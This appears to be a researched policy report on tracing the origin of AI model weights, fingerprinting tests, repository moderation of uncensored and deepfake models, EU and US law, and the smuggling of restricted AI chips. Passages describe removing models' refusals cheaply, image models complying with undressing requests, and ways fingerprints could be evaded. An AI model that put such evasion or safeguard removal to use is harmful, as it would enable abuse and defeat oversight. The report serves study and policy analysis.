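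One test gives two models the same random inputs and finds the outputs that score lowest on average in both. It then checks whether these outputs' scores in the two models rise and fall together from one input to the next. The test counts the models as related if that much agreement would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Training hides most of this pattern. In one experiment, the correlation between a trained model and its untrained self fell to about 0.006 but then levelled off instead of fading to zero. That was enough to detect by averaging over thousands of inputs. With four small models that differed only in their seeds, the test matched each trained model to its own starting point and no other. Some of the matches passed only narrowly, with a p-value of 0.7% against the 1% limit.

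Tong and colleagues then continued training one of these models on program code. SeedPrints still identified it, while four rival fingerprints failed. On a benchmark of 696 pairs that included quantised and merged models, SeedPrints was nearly perfect and did about as well as the best rival.

### When only the answers are available

All of these methods need access to the internals of both models, but an investigator can often reach the suspected copy only through a website. Muah.AI, for example, ran its two Dolphin models under invented names, so an outsider could see only their replies.

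Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, give each model 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of France is", and collect the 20 likeliest next tokens. They compare two models by how far these lists overlap:

overlap = tokens in both lists ÷ tokens in either list

Two lists of 20 with 8 tokens in common contain 32 different tokens, so their overlap is 8 ÷ 32, or 0.25. Wu and colleagues averaged the overlap across all the texts for 32 models with documented relationships. They also calculated a figure that corrects for the overlap that comes simply from two models having the same vocabulary.

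| How the two models are related | Average overlap | Corrected for vocabulary | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on the same data | 0.48 | 0.35 | 3 |
| A derivative and its base | 0.39 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Two sizes of one model family | 0.38 | 0.28 | 36 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.37 | 0.25 | 30 |
| No known connection | 0.22 | 0.17 | 418 |

Overlap is broadly higher for more closely related models, but the pairs with the highest overlap share no weights. A high overlap could mean that one model comes from another or only that both developers used the same data. Pairs with different relationships can also have similar overlap, so Wu and colleagues set no threshold for individual pairs, and the method has no false positive rate.

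Overlap is more useful for narrowing a search. DeepSeek made several models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on output from its R1 model. Wu and colleagues took five of these and ranked 33 candidates for each by overlap. The true base ranked first once and second four times. In two of those four cases, the top candidate was a chat version of the same base.

Quantisation noticeably changes a model's answers. An 8-bit copy of a model with 32 billion weights had an overlap of 0.92 with the original, and a 4-bit copy had 0.85. By this measure, compressing Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 4 bits altered it about as much as the training that taught its base model to follow instructions. The 4-bit copy had an overlap of 0.82 with the full-precision model, which had an overlap of 0.81 with the base model.

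Most of these figures come from a layer near the end of the model, and reading that layer requires access to the weights. The final output distinguishes model families at least as well, with an AUROC of 0.90, and using only the five most likely tokens gives 0.87. But a service that returns only finished text doesn't provide even those five tokens.

The method in *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) needs only text from the suspect model, because it uses multiple-choice questions. It starts with 3,000 questions and selects 40 that the original model gets wrong. The original must confidently choose the same wrong answer whatever order the options are in, and an unrelated model must not tend to make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than correct answers, which any good model might give. The method takes its name from the work of scholars who trace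 manuscripts through inherited variations in the text.

The examiner asks the suspected copy 40 multiple-choice questions four times each, rotating the options, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the original model's. In one illustration, the chat version of a Qwen model made the same choice as its base model on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated Qwen model matched the base on 10, about as many as guessing would produce.

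Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised ones. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. The best of four rival methods detected 19.4%, mainly because the rivals performed poorly when the original and the suspect received prompts in different formats. In another test, Stemma detected 93.5% of suspects that had extra instructions, such as to play a role, or that drew on outside documents. They did not test Stemma against anyone trying to evade it, and they acknowledge that someone familiar with the public questions could weaken it.

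### The order of the training data

A developer who knows the order of a model's training data can run a much more exact test. The test relies on language models remembering recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, a pattern that fine-tuning doesn't completely erase. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names the test after the palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under the new.

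The developer takes a sample of the original's training examples and measures how likely the suspect model finds each one. Some texts are simply easier to predict than others, so the developer also measures their likelihood under an unrelated model and uses the ratio:

test score = rank correlation between log(likelihood under suspect ÷ likelihood under unrelated model) and position in training

If the suspect is unrelated to the original, the order of the original's training examples can't affect it, and the correlation should be close to zero. Most developers shuffle their training data at random, which makes it possible to calculate the exact probability that a given correlation would arise by chance (the p-value).

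The correlations are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Its strength grows roughly with the correlation times the square root of the number of examples. With a correlation of 0.02, the test needs about 79,000 examples to reach a p-value of one in a hundred million. At 64 tokens each, that is about 5 million tokens, the amount Kuditipudi and colleagues used to test derivatives of OLMo, a family of models with published training data.

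Researchers tested more than 40 derivatives of OLMo and Pythia, two open model families, and the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed an apparent error in the official documentation of a Pythia model. Its developers describe it as trained on a dataset without duplicates, but what it memorized matches the order of the training data in the ordinary version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

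One version of the test works on text alone, without access to the suspect model, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred, but the developer has to retrain part of the original several times on reshuffled data. In small experiments, the test stopped working after fairly modest fine-tuning.

The main obstacle is that few outsiders have the training data, and developers may not want to publish it for legal or commercial reasons. Developers can still run the test themselves, but then everyone else has to trust their result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest publishing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

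### Choosing a fingerprint

| Method | What the examiner needs | Changes survived in tests | False positives | Must the developer act before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file and a list of known hashes | None | Practically none | No |
| AWM | Both models' weights | Six kinds, including very long further training, but not quantisation | 0 of 90 pairs | No |
| Residual signature | Both models' weights, with the same dimensions | Further training, pruning, quantisation | None in small tests | No |
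| SeedPrints | Both models' weights, and the ability to run them | Further training on different data, merging, quantisation | Threshold set at 1% | No |
| TokenPrint | Ranked lists of likely tokens, or the weights | 8-bit quantisation, and 4-bit less reliably | No threshold set | No |
| Stemma | Text answers from the suspect and full access to the original | Fine-tuning, merging, quantisation, new instructions | 1%, with 87.8% detection | No |
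| Palimpsestic test | Answers or likelihoods from the suspect and the ordered training data | Fine-tuning, averaging of several derivatives | Any level the examiner chooses | Yes, by shuffling the data and recording the order |

A false positive rate of 1% is acceptable when an investigator already suspects that a model came from a particular original, but it is too high for a search across many models. Comparing a suspect with 1,000 possible originals would produce about ten false matches, and comparing one original with all 3.27 million public repos on Hugging Face would produce nearly 33,000. With its false positive threshold set at one in a hundred million, the palimpsestic test would produce an average of only 0.03 false matches in the Hugging Face search, but it would have to process millions of tokens for each repo.

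Comparing weights is the obvious way to trace a model on a public repository, because anyone can download the weights and the comparison takes seconds. Tests that compare models' answers are mostly useful for services that hide their weights, and they work best once some other clue has shortened the list of candidates.

### Marks planted before release

A developer can plant traces in a model on purpose instead of looking for ones that training left by accident. One way is to adjust the weights so that they contain a hidden pattern, called a watermark. Another is to train the model to give a particular reply to a secret input. If the reply is a random string of 40 binary digits, an unrelated model has about one chance in a trillion of producing it, so a match is very strong evidence of copying.

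Failing to find a mark proves much less than finding one, because later training can remove the mark. Tong and colleagues cite work in which marks survived moderate fine-tuning. But Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey of marks for image classifiers, which found that none reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning. Planting a mark can also make the model slightly worse, according to Zeng and colleagues.

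A developer who has to reveal the secret input to prove a case can't rely on it afterwards. A secret input with a fixed reply is also technically a backdoor, though a harmless one, so a scanner like Microsoft's might flag the original and every copy. Nobody can add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded, so this method won't work for Llama 2, Mixtral and most of the other models behind today's uncensored copies unless their developers marked them before release.

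### Signatures and bills of materials

Every comparison of weights, including Hurtado's audit, needs a genuine original. A publisher can provide an attested reference by signing the model on release.

The publisher makes a manifest, a list of every file in the release with its hash. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible. If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest, and changing the manifest to fit makes the signature invalid.

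An examiner also has to know whose key it is. A public log can help by recording signatures in a form that makes deleted or changed entries easy to notice. A publisher can watch the log for signatures it didn't make, which would suggest someone has stolen its key. An examiner can also use the log to see when each release appeared.

Suppose a company publishes a model with 8 billion weights as four files, signs a manifest of their hashes, and records the signature in a public log. A stranger then quantises the model to 4 bits and uploads it as a single GGUF file under a new name, leaving the base model field blank. The new file's hash isn't in the manifest, so the signature doesn't directly cover it, though it still proves that the four original files are exactly what the company published.

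An examiner can therefore use the originals as a trustworthy reference. Converting the 4-bit weights back to ordinary numbers and comparing fingerprints would probably show that the stranger's file is related to the originals. If the quantising tool always gives the same result with the same settings, the examiner can also check whether the stranger did anything besides quantising. Running the tool on the signed originals should then reproduce the stranger's weights exactly, and a matching hash of the weights would confirm that the stranger made no other changes to them.

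If the settings are unknown, the examiner can look at how much the weights changed. Quantising to 4 bits means rounding each weight to one of 16 levels. In one group of weights, the levels might run from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01, so an original weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03. Simple rounding moves a weight within that range by at most 0.005. If the stranger's copy has 0.06, somebody has probably changed the weight in another way, though some tools use more complicated rounding that can move a weight further. The examiner has to compare the chat template separately.

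Someone who converts a company's released model and redistributes it could make the new file easier to trace by signing a statement that gives the file's hash and identifies the release it came from. If every redistributor did this, an examiner could follow the signatures back to the original. A redistributor could lie, but anyone could test the statement by repeating the conversion.

A bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its parents, training data and licences. The idea comes from ordinary software, where such lists help companies check whether they are using a faulty component. For AI models, the list can be very long, partly because developers now use other models to write training examples, filter data and judge answers. The developers of the Olmo 3 models, for example, used a Qwen model both to generate training data and as a judge during training. *Which Models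 Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) used an AI system to search the public documents of four releases and found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps.

Many of these dependencies leave little or no trace in the finished weights, so a fingerprint can't reveal them. A bill of materials will include them only if the developer knows about them and writes them down. Adhikesaven and colleagues found papers and code that contradicted each other, and in several cases dependencies that the developers hadn't known about. They counted only documented dependencies, so the true number is probably higher.

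Adoption of AI bills of materials and signed weights still seemed limited in 2026. Ajibode and colleagues warn that bills of materials for AI will remain theoretical until someone finds a reliable way to recover the missing metadata. It is less clear how many publishers sign their weights, but Cornelißen advises users to record hashes themselves, which would hardly be necessary if signing were the norm. The fingerprinting studies likewise relied mostly on public documentation to establish which models were related.

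### From ancestry to danger

A fingerprint that survives changes to a model is, for the same reason, a poor guide to whether a copy is dangerous. Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2, but not the base model, to refuse harmful requests. Thakur and Khoury's score for the pair was 0.995, so adding the safeguards hardly affected the fingerprint. Removing them with a small edit would probably affect it just as little. After finding the right original, an examiner still has to study what changed, with an audit like Hurtado's or by testing the copy's behaviour.

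It can also be hard to tell which member of a family a copy came from. Vicuna and the chat version of Llama 2 scored 99.95% and 99.93% when AWM was used to compare them with the base model. A copy of an uncensored edition will resemble both that edition and the harmless original, and the difference between the two scores may be too small to help. These scores also don't show which of two models came first. Dates in a public log can help establish the order if both publishers used one.

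None of these methods identifies the person who made the copy. A fingerprint connects one set of weights to another. Weights may also hold traces of the hardware that produced them, but many people use the same hardware. A signature shows that someone had a particular key, which may belong to an anonymous account. An investigator would usually need the platform's records to identify the account's owner. Casper and colleagues point out that long chains of modification make it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

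## Who has to check a model before passing it on?

A model can pass through up to five parties between its developer and the person who runs it. Someone may alter the model, someone else may repackage it, a repository hosts it, a programmer builds it into an application, and a hosting company rents out the computers that run the application. Any of them could check the model, but in December 2026 EU and US law required few of them to do so, and much of the checking happened under the repositories' own rules.

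### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | Main legal duties concerning weights, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the original weights and its own test results | EU: documentation for general-purpose models, and risk testing for the largest. US: a voluntary federal review |
| Person who alters the model | Exactly what changed | EU: the developer's duties, but only after a very large alteration |
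| Redistributor | Which file it copied and how it compressed it | Usually none as a model provider |
| Repository | Every public file, the account behind it and users' reports | EU: a procedure for reports of illegal content |
| Application builder | The choice of model, its instructions and sometimes users' requests | EU: marking of synthetic pictures, sound and video |
| Hosting company | Who pays and how much computing they use | US: questions about customers, as a condition of getting some chips |

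A redistributor has just downloaded the original, so they can easily record the parent model and its hash. If they don't, everyone who receives the model later needs a fingerprint to recover that information. But a redistributor who compresses thousands of models automatically may never have run most of them, so they can't vouch for how those models behave.

Only the repository can compare accounts with one another, which might reveal a malicious script shared between accounts or likes from accounts with machine-generated names. It cannot see how a model is used after someone downloads it. The application builder knows more at that stage. Muah.AI's operators, for example, knew which models they were running. A company that rented computers to such a service would see only that the customer was paying and using the GPUs, unless it opened the customer's files.

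### The repositories' own rules

Hugging Face makes uploaders responsible for the first check. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), a copy of the rules captured in August, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material before they upload it. The rules also forbid content intended to transmit or generate malicious code, and they let the company moderate other kinds of content, with consent as a "core value".

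None of these clauses mentions refusals. A model that answers every request could presumably write terrorist propaganda or malware, so a strict reading might exclude most uncensored models. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these models, so it evidently doesn't read its rules that way.

Anyone can report a repo. Hugging Face can remove content and close accounts at its own discretion, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* (2026), and an uploader who disputes a legal claim can send a counter-notification. Uploaders can also gate a model, requiring people to accept conditions or ask for access before downloading it. The gate covers only that repo, so once one approved person uploads a copy elsewhere, others can download it without meeting the conditions, much as happened with LLaMA.

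Ollama offers the Dolphin family of uncensored models by default, so its position is different from that of a site that only stores whatever strangers upload.

Civitai, a site that specialises in image models, changed its rules in 2025 to ban a whole class of models. This is the nearest thing to an experiment on what happens when a large repository imposes such a ban.

### Models made to depict real people

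An image model turns a written description into a picture. With further training on photographs of one person, it can produce deepfakes, which are realistic pictures of that person doing anything the user describes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models on the model-sharing site Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These models were downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024.

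About 80% of the deepfake models were adapters. Making one could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of 2,083 deepfake models depicted women. The researchers did not run the models, for ethical reasons, so they judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy".

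Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but not models that could make them. An uploader could therefore share such a model without breaking the rules, as long as the example pictures weren't suggestive. Hugging Face's stricter policy forbade any "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented". Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any model card they examined.

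In a hand-labelled sample, deepfake models made up 3.8% of the image models on Hugging Face and 18.5% of those on Civitai. Hugging Face's stricter policy may have helped, but the comparison is weak evidence of that, because Civitai attracted people who wanted to make pictures and the study used different popularity cut-offs for the two sites. Hugging Face still had nearly 200 deepfake models.

Civitai enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for producing them. The company reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and was removing five to ten models a month.

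In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment processors (the companies that handle card payments) and new rules in the US and Europe. None of the six parties in the table had forced the change. Payment processors can't see model weights, but Civitai could not easily do without them. The uploaders had much less money at stake. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models came to roughly $1,500, or about 4 cents per model.

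Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face, whose rules already prohibited them.

Five thousand is about 15% of the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Uploaders were adding nearly 2,400 a month at the end of 2024, so Civitai may have had about 46,000 by the time of the ban, which would make the share about 11%. Neither figure measures how many models survived, because other copies surely went to other sites and private drives, and uploaders may not have tagged every model. Still, most of the catalogue does not seem to have moved to the most obvious alternative. The ban probably made a particular model harder to find, especially if it depicted a little-known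 person and no archivist had saved it.

Hugging Face then had the problem that Civitai had got rid of. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there, with explicit file names, for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face could have found those models by searching file names, without examining any weights. In July 2026 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to ask the company what it would do about tools on its site that people had reportedly used to make sexual deepfakes of women and children.

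That month Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Hugging Face for the research group AI Forensics. They gave image models an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the person, and seven of the top nine models complied. In August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests applications on Hugging Face for this ability. Applications are easier to test this way than adapters because they are already running on the site and need only a picture and a request, while an adapter first has to be loaded onto the right original model.

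### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts most of its duties for models on the "provider", roughly the company or person that develops a model and releases it under its own name. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider can fulfil these four basic duties without testing whether the model is dangerous.

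The first two duties don't apply to a model with a free and open-source licence if the provider also publishes its weights, its architecture and information on its use. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model, even one with open weights, must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

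Somebody who modifies a model can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

The computing needed to retrain a whole model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, another person would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to cross the threshold. Retraining it on 100 million tokens to remove its refusals would use less than a thousandth of one percent of the original computing. Abliteration and compression can use even less.

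People who uncensor models will therefore almost never become providers under this test. The threshold makes sense for documentation, since a small change shouldn't oblige a hobbyist to document somebody else's training run. But it is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes little compute.

Repositories come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Hawkins and colleagues note that it requires sites with user content to operate a notice-and-takedown procedure. It also bars authorities from imposing a general obligation to monitor everything users store, so a European government that wanted Hugging Face to screen every upload would have to find a way around that ban. Reporting an uncensored text model might not get it taken down, because such a model is not obviously illegal.

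Application builders also have duties. For example, the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic media to mark the output, such as with a watermark. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that a person who runs a downloaded image model at home can often remove the watermark.

### The American control on weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, issued the first American export control specifically for model weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the control covered only the most advanced closed-weight models and left out any model with freely available weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations.

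A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to many countries. The regulatory text by BIS (2025) also covered models made abroad with controlled American chips, including versions later fine-tuned or quantised. This made the control better suited to copying than a list of hashes. Enforcing it on an altered copy would have required a fingerprint or other evidence of where the weights came from.

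If a cloud company rented computing to certain foreign customers for training a model above the threshold, BIS also wanted the company to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

None of this operated in practice. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the auditing office of Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

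Replacing the old rule took several attempts. BIS sent a new rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A different rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the old one. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the control on weights among the provisions the new rule removed. The new rule is interim, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

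The new rule still affects some hosting companies through their chips. Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign. Holland & Knight add that BIS considers whether the immediate customer supplies AI models to a company based in China. A hosting company may therefore have to ask who will receive a model, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests.

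The 2025 control would not have covered Dolphin or the other uncensored models made from published weights, even if BIS had enforced it from the first day. Federal policy has mostly left such models alone. In August 2026 the Trump administration finished a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework left out open-weight models and that the White House did not plan to publish it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies they were considering extending the framework to open weights.

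American law does more about intimate images than about the models that can make them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites that host users' content to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The act applies to images and videos, not to models.

### Should the large repositories have to check?

A legal duty to check models could start with the rules that repositories already have. Hugging Face prohibited models of people who hadn't consented, but thousands were copied there from Civitai. The law could require the company to enforce that rule. Enforcement would be easy for many of these models because the person's name is in the title, and Civitai's record on models of minors suggests that a determined site can keep most models of a prohibited kind off its pages.

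A regulator can also deal with one repository far more easily than with its many users, who may be anonymous and live in different countries. On Civitai, 2,804 accounts had uploaded "Celebrity" models. The largest had uploaded 975, under 3% of the total, and about 1,400 accounts had uploaded more than one. For compressed text models, three redistributors made about half of the uncensored copies, so a duty on large redistributors could work there too.

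Supporters can also point out that Lin and colleagues found malicious services running on uncensored models, and that the women depicted in deepfakes bear the harm while the repository decides how much to spend on preventing it. If a repository waits for reports, victims have to find the models themselves, and they may not know that a model of them exists. A repository could also apply what it learned about one original to the copies.

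Opponents can reply that an uncensored text model is very different from a model of a named woman. A security tester may need working attack code, a novelist may want a convincing murderer, and a researcher who studies refusals needs a model without them. Most of the applications that Garcia and colleagues found could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and a repository can't tell which from the weights alone.

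False alarms would hurt small developers most. Hurtado's audit wrongly flagged about one harmless model in nine. Mistral AI could get someone at Hugging Face to review a wrongful removal, but a student with one model might wait weeks or give up. If a law punished repository operators for each dangerous model they missed but not for harmless ones they deleted, they would have good reason to delete everything their scanners flagged.

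A duty that applied only to large repositories would also send some uploaders to small sites that check nothing, not even for malicious code. The Civitai archivists took only weeks to fill Hugging Face with banned models, and a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues studied were already on at least one other platform. Other uploaders would stay but stop describing their models honestly. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some deepfake makers already disguised their models' purpose to stay within the rules. Most counts of uncensored models depend on honest names and descriptions, so a crackdown could make these models much harder to find.

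The case for a duty to check seems stronger for models of real people. The wrong is fairly clear, few honest uses would suffer, and the repository doesn't need to interpret the weights. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring uploaders to show evidence of consent before a site hosts such a model. Some uploaders would lie or leave out the person's name, but honest ones could comply with a signed form. The duty could still work despite the move to Hugging Face, which is a reason to apply it to every large repository at once. The 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models accounted for only about 10% of downloads, so checking just the popular ones would achieve little.

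A duty to remove uncensored text models would require more accurate tests than those now available and would lead to the deletion of a good deal of legitimate work. A lighter duty could require large redistributors to record which file they started from and what they did to it. A developer who discovered a backdoor in an original model would then know which copies to warn people about.

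## How do restricted AI chips reach buyers they were not sold to?

US law puts few limits on passing on published model weights, but its restrictions on advanced chips continue to apply after the first sale. A dealer in Malaysia may need a US licence to sell a server to another company in Malaysia. Diversion still happens, partly because US officials have few powers in the countries where chips are resold. Once a chip reaches China, local dealers can sell it without breaking Chinese law.

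### What the rules restrict

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most powerful chips to China and has refused them by default, as C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. The requirement covers Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 and its newer, more powerful Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for sales of the H200 and less advanced chips, including the A100 and H100, that meet certain conditions. BIS still refuses licences for Blackwell chips by default. US rules treat Hong Kong like mainland China. They also require a licence for sales to a Chinese-headquartered company's subsidiaries in other countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement for subsidiaries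 to November 2023.

The interim rule of 19 November 2026 extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers need a licence to send the chips to these countries or to transfer them within one. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. BIS will decide each application separately and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

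### Small orders inside large contracts

Some restricted chips appear in Chinese government records, since buying them isn't an offence there. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 per chip. The chips were single items in contracts worth millions of dollars, so a search of only the contract titles could easily have missed them. The sellers were companies without recognised credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

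*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a report for the business-intelligence company WireScreen, traces a much larger network of 374 organisations through more than 3,800 military and government records. The network includes military units, defence universities, commercial dealers and shell companies (which exist mainly on paper).

In response, an Nvidia spokesman argued that the amounts in WireScreen's documents are minuscule because advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips, Tom's Hardware reports. That is a good reason to doubt that these purchases are a way to build a leading model. The 56 chips that C4ADS found would fill seven ordinary eight-chip servers. But one such server can run a large open-weight model, so a military laboratory could still do useful work with it. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly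 mentioned, so procurement records are better evidence of who gets restricted chips than of how many reach China.

### Shipments through third countries

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one of the H100 servers in the California indictment.

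Such a shipment can be hard to recognise when there is a legitimate reason for part of its journey. Vietnam has facilities that test chips, for example, so a delivery there from Taiwan looks normal. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports C4ADS's finding that two Hong Kong companies dominated the imports at the other end of the journey. One of them traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025. If that trade is part of the $13.4 million, it makes up almost two thirds of the total. Some records also lacked a weight or freight cost, or gave suspiciously round values. These oddities justify inspecting a shipment but don't establish what it contained.

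National trade statistics suggest that much more has travelled this way. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by the research institute Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could have innocent explanations, since customs authorities don't always classify goods or record their origin and destination in the same way. The statistics also don't identify buyers or particular servers.

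Criminal cases provide that kind of detail, though on a smaller scale. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a smuggling ring in Texas. GZERO Media reports that the ring allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from $160 million worth of chips bound for Hong Kong and mainland China. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth roughly $40 million to China. The defendants allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers to move the servers, a type that Nvidia's chief executive had insisted was too big to smuggle.

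### The Super Micro case

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and the manager was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the accused deceived it.

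The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the alleged route. Liaw and the manager worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company what to order, and the company bought the servers as if for itself. Many of the servers travelled from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The paperwork named the Southeast Asian company as the end user throughout. The indictment calls it "Company-1", but Engadget, citing Bloomberg, identifies it as OBON, the Bangkok company that lacked the power for its servers.

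Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, including any that stayed in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, so the total alleged diversion lies between those two figures. According to a passage of the indictment quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), "most of the servers" that Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China. If that means most by value, and the defendants were behind all the orders, the total is at least $1.25 billion.

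The rush in those few weeks may have been due to the AI Diffusion Rule, which was set to apply from mid-May and would have required licences for many more countries. Liaw had promised a customer 512 B200 chips and written "Let us run fast before May 13!", according to messages in the indictment that Fortune (2026) quotes.

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and the Taiwan manager worked to lift the holds, and that the manager arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases for data-centre space. The defendants also allegedly used non-working replicas to deceive the company's auditors and prepare for a government inspection. By this account, compliance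 staff noticed a problem, but senior people with an interest in the sales were able to interfere with the response.

The missing electricity was a warning sign that didn't depend on anyone inside Super Micro. A supplier can estimate how much power an order needs:

power needed = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server and cooling

Epoch estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips. Dividing the 100 megawatts that officials mention by 80,000 gives 1,250 watts per chip, which is plausible for this kind of hardware. A supplier could have done this calculation before each shipment and asked the buyer's landlord or electricity company to confirm the power supply. Nvidia's argument about start-ups could explain a first order, but it becomes harder to believe as the orders continue and no building appears.

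### Companies with unclear owners

US officials noticed that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, had imported more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch quotes reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it checked. The missing 50,000 or so could have gone to China, but some might have been in storage or at places that Nvidia didn't check.

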